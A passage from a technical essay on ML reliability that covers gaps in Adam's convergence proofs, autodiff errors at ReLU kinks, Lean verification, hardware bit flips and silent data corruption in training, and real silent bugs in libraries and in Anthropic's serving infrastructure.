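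Nobody trains networks with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, including the usual ones, Adam fails on some problem. In one of their simulations, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the gradient is 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again goes to 1.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the result to every choice of β₁ and β₂, using a three-step cycle with gradients 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is small. At the usual settings this failure is very mild. The paper's formulas imply that δ has to be below about 0.00005, so the total loss is almost flat, and the loss per step at the worst value of x is less than 0.00004 higher than at the best.

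### The corrected method

AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one, so its effective step size can't rise. In Reddi and colleagues' experiments, it reached a lower training loss than Adam on small image-classification networks.

Reddi and colleagues' proof for AMSGrad also had an error. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, noticed that one step replaces a factor with a larger one in front of a term that can be negative. When the term is negative, the larger factor lowers the product, so the result may not be an upper bound. In the 101-step example, the term is about 0.0013 at the first step and −0.0009 at the second. Tran and Le found the same error in Adam's original proof and in three other papers. Reddi and colleagues published a corrected proof 12 days later, with a bound that is larger by a constant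 factor. By then their paper had won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

The corrected theorem still didn't match practice, because it requires β₁ to shrink during training, while developers keep it constant. *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) showed that only the method of proof required this condition, and removed it. The theorem also assumes convexity, which is harder to do without. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives simple non-convex problems on which AMSGrad can end at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby.

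Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, according to Heilman and Mohanty. One possible reason is that a single large gradient can permanently shrink AMSGrad's steps. If a weight's gradients are usually about 1 and one bad batch produces a gradient of 100, v jumps to about 11 with β₂ = 0.999. AMSGrad's steps for that weight are then less than a third of their former size for the rest of training, whereas Adam's recover within a few thousand iterations.

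### Why Adam usually works

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that the counterexample reverses the usual order of choices. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then pick a problem that defeats them. Developers start with a problem and adjust the settings to it. In this paper, which extends *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero if β₁ < √β₂ and

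β₂ ≥ 1 − O((1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵)

where n is the number of batches in the dataset and O hides a constant. The theorem doesn't require a convex loss. They also show that Adam can diverge when β₂ is too small. When they tried 2,500 combinations of settings on two standard image collections, the error was 1.4 times larger in a region where both settings were small.

The theorem is useful in practice because it implies that smaller batches need a larger β₂, which a developer who believed the 2014 theorem would have had no reason to expect. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model with 1.2 billion weights trained best with β₂ = 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more.

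The theorem is a weak guarantee for the usual settings. With 1,000 batches, n⁵ is 10¹⁵, so β₂ would have to be far closer to 1 than 0.999 is, unless the hidden constant is enormous. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their threshold is the lowest possible. Heilman and Mohanty also report gaps, which they consider fixable, in Zhang and colleagues' proof of divergence. The proof seems to miss some of the settings it should cover, and it uses functions that jump at one point unless a parameter has one particular value.

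The theorem also assumes that gradients change gradually as the weights change. Many networks violate this assumption because they contain kinks.

### Derivatives at a kink

ReLU, one of the most common functions in neural networks, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, but it has no slope at zero. Software still has to use some number for the slope there, and TensorFlow and PyTorch use 0.

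Setting ReLU′(0) to 0 can give the wrong derivative for a function that has no kink. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its derivative is always 1. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program, computes the derivative as ReLU′(x) + ReLU′(−x), which is 0 + 0 = 0 at x = 0. If x were trained towards 2 starting from 0, the gradient would be zero and x would never move, though training would work normally from almost any other starting point.

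*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) cites several proofs, including one that Lee published with others in 2020, that the points where automatic differentiation gives a wrong derivative have measure zero for a large class of programs. A number drawn at random from a continuous range therefore has zero probability of being one of them. But a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and every finite set has measure zero, so the proofs don't rule out a wrong derivative at every number the computer can store.

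Lee and colleagues show that this can happen. A simple program of the same kind works for an imaginary computer whose only numbers are −1, 0 and 1. It starts with x and, for each of the three numbers c, adds

ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) − (x − c)

Each added term is always zero, so the program still computes x. But at x = c, the software gives that term a slope of −1 instead of 0, so the derivative is computed as 0 instead of 1 at all three numbers.

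Automatic differentiation is more reliable on realistic networks. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own bias, an adjustable number added to its input, automatic differentiation is correct wherever the network has a derivative. With biases, the earlier example becomes ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂). At the point where the software went wrong, this function has a kink as b₁ varies, so it has no derivative there for the software to get wrong. The result usually doesn't cover convolutional layers, because many of their outputs share a bias, but Lee and colleagues prove that errors are still rare in networks that use them.

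For networks with biases, they also show that the share of weight settings that lie on a kink is at most n/|M|, where n is the number of kinks in the network's units and |M| is the number of values a weight can take. For a million ReLU units and 32-bit weights, this limit is about 0.02%. A 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 values, so the limit for the same network is above 100% and is uninformative.

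In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of ReLU′(0) matters in practice. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed gradients differed considerably about half the time. This is compatible with a tiny share of bad weight settings, because each gradient combines many units and examples. If 128 examples pass through a million units, and each result has a one in 200 million chance of being exactly zero, at least one zero will occur in about 47% of batches.

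Coarser formats such as BF16 produce more exact zeros, because nearly equal numbers more often round to the same value and cancel. Bertoin and colleagues found that 0 seemed to be the best value for ReLU's derivative at zero when training with plain gradient descent. The choice mattered less with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, or with Adam.

### Explanations and guarantees

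Adam's convergence theorem served mainly as an explanation. Developers could see from their own training runs that Adam worked, and the counterexample didn't change those results. However, Reddi and colleagues mention that people had already seen Adam and similar methods fail to converge on some tasks, such as those with very many possible outputs. Anyone who trusted the false theorem would have looked for the cause outside the algorithm.

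A guarantee substitutes for evidence that nobody can collect. No one can test an aircraft's collision-avoidance network on every combination of its inputs, so people who rely on a proof about it have no other protection in the untested cases. If the proof lacks a necessary condition, it gives no protection, and the failure can be large. The 2014 theorem implies that Adam's average regret approaches zero on Reddi and colleagues' problem, but Adam settles at the worst available point. When a privacy guarantee is false, users may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

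The points where kinks make the computed derivative wrong form a set of measure zero. This helps to explain why wrong derivatives seldom ruin training, but it doesn't guarantee that a computer will avoid those points, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers.

A correct theorem can also be too weak to serve as a guarantee. According to Zhang and colleagues, several recent proofs about Adam give bounds proportional to 1/ε, where ε is a small constant that programs add to √v to avoid dividing by zero. Its default value is 10⁻⁸, which multiplies the bound by 100 million.

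### What a proof assistant would have caught

Shah thought that ordinary written proofs about designs were usually good enough. Adam's proof counts against him, since its error stayed in a heavily used paper for more than three years and the published repair contained another. A proof assistant would have exposed both errors, but not every problem in this history:

| Problem | Would Lean have exposed it? |
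|---|---|
| Adam's proof needs an effective step size that never rises | Yes, because the claim is false and has no proof |
| AMSGrad's proof enlarges the factor on a term that may be negative | Yes, for the same reason |
| The divergence proof misses some settings | Yes, if the theorem states which settings it covers |
| Software returns 0 as the derivative of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0 | Only if the specification covers every x, not almost every x |
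| Developers apply a theorem about real numbers to machine numbers | No, because the theorem is true |
| Developers apply a theorem about convex losses to neural networks | No, because a true theorem can be misapplied |

Several groups checked proofs of this kind by machine in 2026. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates published optimisation proofs into Lean, including one for stochastic mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. The published proof takes one step directly, but the Lean version needed an extra lemma with technical conditions on the random quantities. Adam's proof went wrong at a step that was similarly easy to overlook.

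*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports a 7,384-line Lean proof of the convergence theory of an accelerated form of gradient descent. A separate program rechecked its ten main theorems. *AI4SLT* (2026) covers part of the probability theory used to show that a model trained on a sample will also do well on new data.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean proofs of two theorems about the shape of loss functions and proposes that suitable theoretical results in machine learning should increasingly come with such proofs. Its authors chose these theorems partly because they could build everything the proofs needed from the mathematics already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Results that require adding more to that foundation will be harder to check.

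A machine-checked theorem can also leave the difficult part as an assumption. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) contains Lean proofs of error bounds for boosting, a way of combining many weak predictors into a strong one. Where a result depends on a statistical claim, the Lean version includes that claim as an explicit hypothesis without proving it.

Adam's theorem could pass Lean's checks in the same way if someone added the hypothesis that the effective step size never rises and repaired the smaller slip, but the theorem would then no longer apply to Adam as people use it. Reddi and colleagues proved a theorem of this form for a variant of Adam in which β₂ can rise during training. They state the condition, so a reader can check whether particular settings meet it.

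## What hardware faults do to a network

Even a correct theorem about a training method assumes that the chip does the program's arithmetic correctly, and chips occasionally don't. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory, and a badly made or worn circuit may give wrong answers only when it is hot or busy. These errors often go undetected, and engineers then call them silent data corruption.

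Researchers measure the harm from hardware faults by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a system's values and observing the effect. A typical fault does almost nothing, but the worst can ruin a network by changing a single bit.

### One flipped bit

In the 32-bit floating-point format, a computer stores 0.5 as 1 × 2⁻¹. What happens when one of the 32 bits flips depends on its position:

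| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the significand | 0.50000006 | 0.00000006 |
| Highest bit of the significand | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sign | −0.5 | 1 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | 0.00000000000000000003 | 0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Only the last flip, which changes the highest exponent bit, is likely to matter. If a unit adds up a thousand inputs, changing one weight from 0.5 to −0.5 barely affects the sum, but changing it to 1.7 × 10³⁸ makes the other terms negligible. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network, so flipping it makes them enormous. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only bring a weight closer to zero.

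The damage also depends on the number format. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768. BF16 has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format, so the same flip is just as bad in either. A random flip is also twice as likely to hit the highest exponent bit in BF16 as in the 32-bit format, because a BF16 number has half as many bits.

### How many failures the theory allows

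John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts in lectures of 1952, which appeared in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*. His simplest method is to run three copies of the machine and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the component that counts the votes fails with probability ε. The final answer is then wrong with a probability of at most

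ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

For η = 5% and ε = 1%, voting lowers the error to about 1.7%. If the machine votes again after every stage, the error settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1% because the last component has that chance of failing. If ε is one sixth or more, voting can't stop errors from accumulating, and in the long run the output is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann avoided the limit set by the last component by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and reading the bundle as "on" if nearly all its wires were on.

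Nobody builds a neural network in triplicate, but most networks have more neurons than they need. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how much protection the surplus gives. Their simplest theorem is about a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons send signals between 0 and 1. The network approximates some function with an error of at most E′, and its user can accept an error of up to E. The network stays within that limit, whichever neurons stop working, if the number of failed neurons is at most

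(E − E′)/w

where w is the largest weight leading from the hidden layer to the output. The reason is that a dead neuron sends 0 instead of a value up to 1, so it changes the output by at most w. If E is 0.1, E′ is 0.04 and w is 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons. A network that only just meets its accuracy target can't safely lose any.

The worst-case bound depends on the largest weight, because it has to hold even if the most important neurons fail on the input where they matter most. It is pessimistic for ordinary random failures, so *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) bounds the expected error instead. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) proves a probabilistic guarantee for cases where a small random share of the neurons fails and neighbouring neurons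 in a layer behave alike.

The theorem about dead neurons doesn't cover a neuron that sends a wrong value instead of nothing. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that if signals can be arbitrarily large, no network can tolerate even one such neuron. This is the relevant case for a flipped exponent bit, at least in networks that use ReLU, since ReLU has no upper limit. If something does limit the signals, the network can tolerate some wrong values, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. At each later layer, the bound on the error grows by a factor of

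K × (number of working neurons) × (largest weight)

where K is the steepest slope of the activation function. For the sigmoid function K is ¼, so with 100 working neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, the factor is 2.5. After ten layers, the bound is about 9,500 times as large. Real errors seldom grow like this, because they partly cancel, but the theorem can't rely on that.

### Random faults

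Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, simulated particle strikes on specialised chips that run image classifiers. They tested four networks, injecting 3,000 random faults into each storage element they studied, one per run. They counted a fault as harmful if it changed the network's top answer.

Most faults didn't change the network's answer. When AlexNet, a well-known classifier, ran with 32-bit floating-point numbers, a fault in the arithmetic circuits changed its answer 0.38% of the time. Networks tolerate faults partly because they discard a lot of what they compute. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small area of the image. In a test with 16-bit numbers, these two operations removed about 84% of the faults before they reached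 AlexNet's last layer.

How often a fault changed the network's answer depended strongly on the number format. Some chips use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits before and after the point. With a 32-bit format that could hold values up to about two million, 7.19% of faults changed AlexNet's answer. With another 32-bit format that could only hold values up to 32, the rate was roughly 240 times lower. Without faults, AlexNet's values never went much beyond 690 in either direction, so nearly all of the range up to two million only allowed faults to produce bigger errors.

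The effects of faults also depended on the network. Li and colleagues injected faults into a chip's main buffer, where a wrong value can be used many times. These faults changed the answer of ConvNet, a small five-layer classifier, in 70% of cases, but changed AlexNet's in only 0.16%.

Even a low failure rate can be too high for some uses. In one simulation, a fault made a network classify a truck as a bird, which might stop a self-driving car from braking. A safety standard for road vehicles suggests a limit of fewer than ten failures of this kind per billion hours for such a car's main chip. By the same study's estimates, faults in the buffers alone would cause about 157 such failures per billion hours with ConvNet and about three with AlexNet.

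A particle strike affects a value briefly, but a faulty memory cell can keep a weight wrong for as long as the network is in use. In *Ares* (2018), Reagen, Gupta and colleagues flipped random bits in the stored weights of six networks and raised the rate until accuracy suffered. Their simulator matched a real chip to within 12%. With every network in the same 16-bit fixed-point format, the most tolerant, a small digit classifier, lost no accuracy when up to six bits in a million were wrong. The least tolerant, a large image classifier called VGG16, tolerated only four in a billion.

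Conventional computers typically need an error rate of around one in 10¹⁵, so even VGG16 tolerates a rate millions of times higher. VGG16 has about 135 million 16-bit weights, so its limit of four wrong bits in a billion allows only about nine wrong bits in total. The small digit classifier has only 600,000 weights but can tolerate nearly 60 wrong bits.

Faults had almost no effect on accuracy up to a threshold, after which accuracy eventually fell steeply. The decline was more gradual for some kinds of layer than for others, and the most tolerant layer could withstand up to 2,781 times as many errors as the least tolerant one. Results also varied widely between trials. When Reagen and colleagues flipped one bit in a thousand in the digit classifier, its average error over 100 trials was 12.2%, but the median was only 6.8%, because a minority of trials had much higher error.

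Researchers have recently built similar tools for language models. The tool in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flips bits in a graphics chip's registers while the chip executes individual instructions, and can inject several faults in one run. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, which injects faults into different parts of a model and at different stages of generating an answer. Its developers argue that earlier tools were tied to particular models or ignored the differences between those stages.

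### The worst single fault

Testing random faults shows their usual effect, but not the worst one possible. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for the most harmful single-bit flip in each weight of 19 image classifiers. They tested every bit in the smaller networks and a selection in the larger ones. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy.

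In most networks, 40% to 50% of the weights were vulnerable. Most networks also had at least one weight where flipping one bit eliminated over 90% of the accuracy. Nearly all the harmful flips were in the exponent, especially its highest bit. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared flip directions, every harmful flip was from 0 to 1.

The vulnerable share is close to half because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a positive weight becomes enormous, the next unit usually receives an enormous positive number and passes it on. If a negative weight becomes enormous, the unit receives an enormous negative number and outputs zero, so the fault amounts to one dead neuron. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%.

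Adding neurons did not protect the network. When the width of each layer was doubled, about half the weights were still vulnerable, so the wider network had more vulnerable weights. This is consistent with the theory that surplus neurons make a network more robust, because that theory is about neurons that stop producing output. The remaining neurons can make up for a missing one, but they can't offset a signal of 10³⁸.

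Harmful bit flips are common enough to occur by chance. In VGG16 with 32-bit weights, about 42% of the weights have one bit out of 32 whose flip does serious harm, so a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of doing such harm. After about 52 random flips, the chance that at least one was harmful is about 50%.

Hong and colleagues mention a much more reassuring earlier experiment, in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. But judging by a network of the same size in the newer study, about 40 of those errors should have been harmful if they were random bit flips in 32-bit weights. The earlier experiment therefore probably used a narrower number format or a milder kind of error. A claim that a network survives thousands of faults is of little use unless it specifies the number format and the kind of error.

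A network can also fail because it loses a single weight. In 2024 a group led by Mengxia Yu reported that some large language models contain a handful of weights this important, which they called super weights. Setting one of them to zero could leave a model with billions of weights unable to produce sensible text. This is an exception to the usual argument for graceful degradation, which assumes that many units contribute about equally. It also illustrates why El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound depends on the largest weight.

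*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) looks for super weights in six models and finds that developers can't adapt a model by training only the most important ones, between 100 and 8,192 of them, while freezing everything else.

A random fault is very unlikely to hit a super weight. If one of a model's seven billion weights is indispensable, a fault in a random weight has a one in seven billion chance of hitting it. Super weights therefore hardly affect a model's average fault tolerance, but they matter a great deal to anyone who needs a guarantee.

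### Silent corruption in large training runs

Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for months, so even rare faults become routine. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Both figures omit any corruption that went unnoticed.

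Earlier reports from Meta and Google, which Ma and colleagues cite, traced silent corruption in their data centres to particular chips whose defects appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use. A chip can therefore pass its tests and start to fail months later, during a training run.

Most studies of such faults simulate them. Ma and colleagues instead used 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn for producing silent errors. They trained the same model on a faulty server and a healthy one at the same time, with both performing every operation in the same order, so any difference between the two had to come from the faulty hardware.

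Three of the servers made no errors in the first experiment, while on the worst one nearly 3% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong. Some of the wrong values were off by a factor of more than a hundred. But the errors had much less effect on the gradient as a whole. Even in the worst step on the worst server, the difference between the faulty and correct gradients was 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. An error of that size turns the gradient by at most 3°, which by the earlier bound for gradient descent reduces the guaranteed progress per step by less than 0.3%.

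When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the loss on the faulty servers stayed nearly identical to that on the healthy one, although the weights drifted steadily apart. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most of the servers, however often those servers made errors. This suggests that a small disturbance is enough to lead training to a different solution, and that this solution is usually about as good.

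The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty hardware scored about as well as those trained on the healthy server. They answered some questions differently, but no more often than a model trained on a healthy server with the examples in another order.

The model fine-tuned on one faulty server scored zero on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test. The model from the healthy server scored 91%, and the original model scored 56% without fine-tuning. The failed model's loss had suddenly jumped near the end of training. The loss had jumped on other servers too, but earlier, and further training had repaired the damage. The same faulty server produced good models for two other sets of questions.

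This result shows that a network may seem to tolerate errors because training keeps correcting them, and that correction stops when training ends. It also shows that the loss is a poor warning of errors. On another server, errors constantly disturbed the calculations, but the loss never showed it.

These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of one bad server, since each model was trained entirely on it. In a large run, the gradients from hundreds of healthy servers would dilute its errors. But the pretraining experiments may have been too short, or the models too small, to show the sudden jumps in loss that developers have seen in real runs.

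In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected occasional faults into the pretraining of models with between 60 million and 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss, and others changed the weights permanently. Some produced a NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. A NaN spreads to almost everything calculated from it, but is easy to detect.

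Where a fault occurs also matters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that while a model computes its output, the part most sensitive to faults is the attention calculation, which determines how much the model draws on each word when processing the others. Faults there had lasting effects on training. While the gradients were being calculated, a fault's location mattered much less than the typical size of the numbers involved. This agrees with the bit-flip example, in which a number's exponent determines how much a flip can change it.

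### Range checks and redundancy

The most harmful faults produce enormous numbers, so an obvious defence is to check for them. Li and colleagues recorded the range of values in each layer during normal operation, widened it by 10%, and treated anything outside it as an error. In a test with 180,000 injected faults, this caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the network's answer. It also raised false alarms for about 10% of all injected faults. For one chip design using 32-bit floating-point numbers, the estimated failure rate fell from 8.55 to 0.35 per billion hours.

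Range checks work only if harmful values look abnormal. In the narrow fixed-point formats, harmful values often look normal, and in ConvNet even a small error could change the answer, so Li and colleagues left these cases out of the test. Range checks therefore do little to protect ConvNet, the network that most needed protection.

Designers can also prevent enormous numbers instead of detecting them. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in AlexNet with a version that never returns more than 6, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%. Storing the weights of digit classifiers in low-precision formats reduced the share from 50% to 1–2%. These changes may require retraining the network.

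Von Neumann's method of triplicating everything would reduce failures by a factor of a million in the storage circuits that Li and colleagues considered, but the circuits would take up 3.5 times the space. Protecting the most sensitive bits most heavily could reduce failures a hundredfold with only 20% to 25% more space. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on this work, still describes full duplication as too expensive.

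Large training runs can get redundancy with less extra hardware, because they already consist of many groups of chips doing the same job on different data. Ma and colleagues first tried adding checksums to the matrix multiplications, but these didn't detect errors reliably. They suggest adding one spare group that rotates through the others, repeating one group's work at each step and comparing the gradients. In a run with 100 groups, this would require about 1% more chips and could check each group once every 100 steps. It would soon detect a chip that is always wrong, but it could easily miss one that fails for a few steps and then recovers.

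Altenbernd and Wiesner recompute the latest training step only when they detect a weight update that might be harmful. This effectively limited the damage from faults in their experiments. Xia and colleagues always recompute the sensitive attention calculation and use safeguards that need less computation elsewhere. With these protections, training two models with around a billion weights or fewer stayed close to a run without faults and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

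All these forms of repetition depend on von Neumann's assumption that the copies fail independently. This is reasonable for a particle strike or a defect in one chip. However, a chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake when it repeats a step, so a different chip has to check the result. Using a different chip doesn't catch a bug in the training code, because every chip runs the same code and will produce the same wrong answer.

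## Whether errors are found without proofs

No kind of hardware redundancy removes bugs in training code, so developers must find them in other ways. Shah expected people to catch a dangerous bug in time, whereas Selsam and colleagues argued that a bug can go unnoticed indefinitely because poor results have many other possible causes. Surveys of real bugs and detailed accounts of a few of them show how long silent errors have lasted and how people found them.

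### What the surveys contain

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum questions about neural network programs, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the 375 relevant faults into 92 types, then surveyed 21 other developers. For 13 of the 15 broader groups of faults, at least half of those surveyed had encountered a fault in that group.

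The written records and the interviews turned up different faults. The most common fault in the written records was an array of the wrong shape, which often stops a program with an error message. The interviewees more often mentioned missing steps in preparing the data, a badly chosen network structure, too little data or wrong labels. Of the 92 types of fault, 27 came up only in the interviews. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did." Many of the other faults were poor design choices, which a proof that the code matches the design would not expose.

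Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, studied bugs inside a library instead of in the programs that use it. They reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the main programming interface to TensorFlow, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. About 30% of these were wrong calculations, 21% wrong settings, 19% misleading messages and 13% errors in saving or reloading a model. After one user saved and reloaded a model with 100% accuracy, it got only half its answers right. Another user set the step size to zero, but training still moved a weight from 0.9 to 0.005 in ten steps. Some bugs were harmless, such as a progress bar that flooded the screen with equals signs. But 13 of the wrong calculations were in the most serious of four classes, in which the model's results change completely.

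A newer survey, *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), collected 88 silent training errors with known causes from across the whole training system. Users' own code and the training frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. A proof about a library's gradient code would cover only some of these sources. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 bugs in three frameworks that came from dividing a model's training among many chips.

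None of these surveys shows what share of silent errors people find, because each includes only errors that somebody found. Tambon and colleagues also required that someone had fixed the bug, and Jiang and colleagues that someone had explained it. The surveys probably overstate how harmful a typical silent error is, since people are more likely to notice harmful ones. They probably also understate how long silent errors last, since they omit long-lived errors that nobody has found yet.

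### Two errors in widely used libraries

Programs that train image classifiers often crop or flip each image at random to get more variety from the same data. PyTorch can prepare images in several processes at once, called workers. Each worker can start as a copy of the main program, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. The workers then produce identical "random" numbers. With four workers, four different images get the same crop, then the next four share another crop.

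PyTorch's documentation warned about this, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, but few people seem to have acted on the warning. In 2021 Tanel Pärnamaa searched more than 100,000 public projects for ones that used NumPy's random numbers with several workers. Over 95% of the projects that did so had the problem, including PyTorch's official tutorial and code from OpenAI. The training data was only a little less varied than intended, so the results would not have revealed the cause. The blog post *The quest for PRNG* argues that the behaviour is a feature, which is defensible if the documentation is the specification.

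The other library error came from averaging averages. When a batch of text is too large for a chip's memory, developers split it into parts, compute a gradient for each part and combine the gradients before updating the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once. Suppose one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 1, and the other has 90 tokens with an average loss of 3. The average over all tokens is (10 × 1 + 90 × 3)/100 = 2.8, but the average of the two averages is 2. The faulty method gives each token in the short part nine times as much influence as a token in the long part.

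Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library for language models, contained this error for years before its developers corrected it in October 2024. Users had noticed that runs with and without accumulation gave different losses when they should have matched. The error changed the training objective mildly, by weighting the loss differently than intended. Three years earlier, Tambon and colleagues had described the same arithmetic in Keras, where it affected only the displayed loss. Lu and colleagues cite a related loss-scaling mistake in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, which developers and users discussed for months before they identified it.

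### Weights that drifted apart in BLOOM

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights. An open research project called BigScience trained it over three and a half months in 2022 on 384 graphics chips. Most of its layers were too large for one chip, so each chip held a slice of them. Each chip also held a complete copy of some small layers that rescale the signals, and these copies had to stay identical.

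The copies drifted apart because of a bug in gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks unusually large gradients. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the project's weight-update code came from DeepSpeed, a library for training on many chips. For the copied layers, this code clipped the gradient only on the first chip. For example, if clipping should halve a gradient of 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, plain gradient descent changes a weight of 1 to 0.99 on the first chip and 0.98 on the others.

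The loss looked normal throughout, and Jiang and colleagues report that the error went unnoticed for ten days. The developers found it by luck while investigating a different problem. Diagnosing and fixing it took another 4 to 12 days, depending on which of Jiang and colleagues' figures one uses.

The harm would have appeared later, when someone merged the chips' copies into a single file to use the model. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps of training and by 4.7% after 4,000. The rest of the network had presumably adapted to the mismatched copies, so it tolerated the error only while it ran on the same arrangement of chips.

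Developers can overlook even a visible symptom. Jiang and colleagues report that while Bloomberg was training BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the loss stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed. This weakens the argument that a serious bug would be easy to notice.

### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is about errors in running a finished model, where training can't compensate for them. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among servers increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, after 30 days.

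A misconfiguration on 25 August caused a second problem, in which Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed that change eight days later.

The remaining bug was in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program then picks one of the most likely at random. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its program sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two parts of the calculation used different precision and got different results for which token that was. Engineers added a workaround, then fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround in August 2025, which exposed the compiler bug. This bug made a fast method for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, but only for some batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic reversed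 the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic gives several reasons, including noisy tests and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations. The model's tolerance of errors, which makes a bug less harmful, also made these bugs harder to detect. Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes."

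A rare fault is hard to detect from average scores. Suppose a bug misroutes 0.8% of requests, and misrouted requests fail 40% of the time instead of 20%. The overall failure rate then rises by only 0.16 percentage points. By a rough calculation, a developer testing the live service would need about a million questions before the change and another million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the bug misrouted 16% of requests, about 2,500 questions before and 2,500 after would be enough. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it promised in its account to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

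### Gradient checks, references and properties

Developers have several ways of looking for errors that don't rely on average scores. For gradients, the simplest is the numerical check that would expose the faulty softplus derivative, here applied to the loss by moving a weight θ a small distance h in each direction:

[L(θ + h) − L(θ − h)] / 2h ≈ dL/dθ

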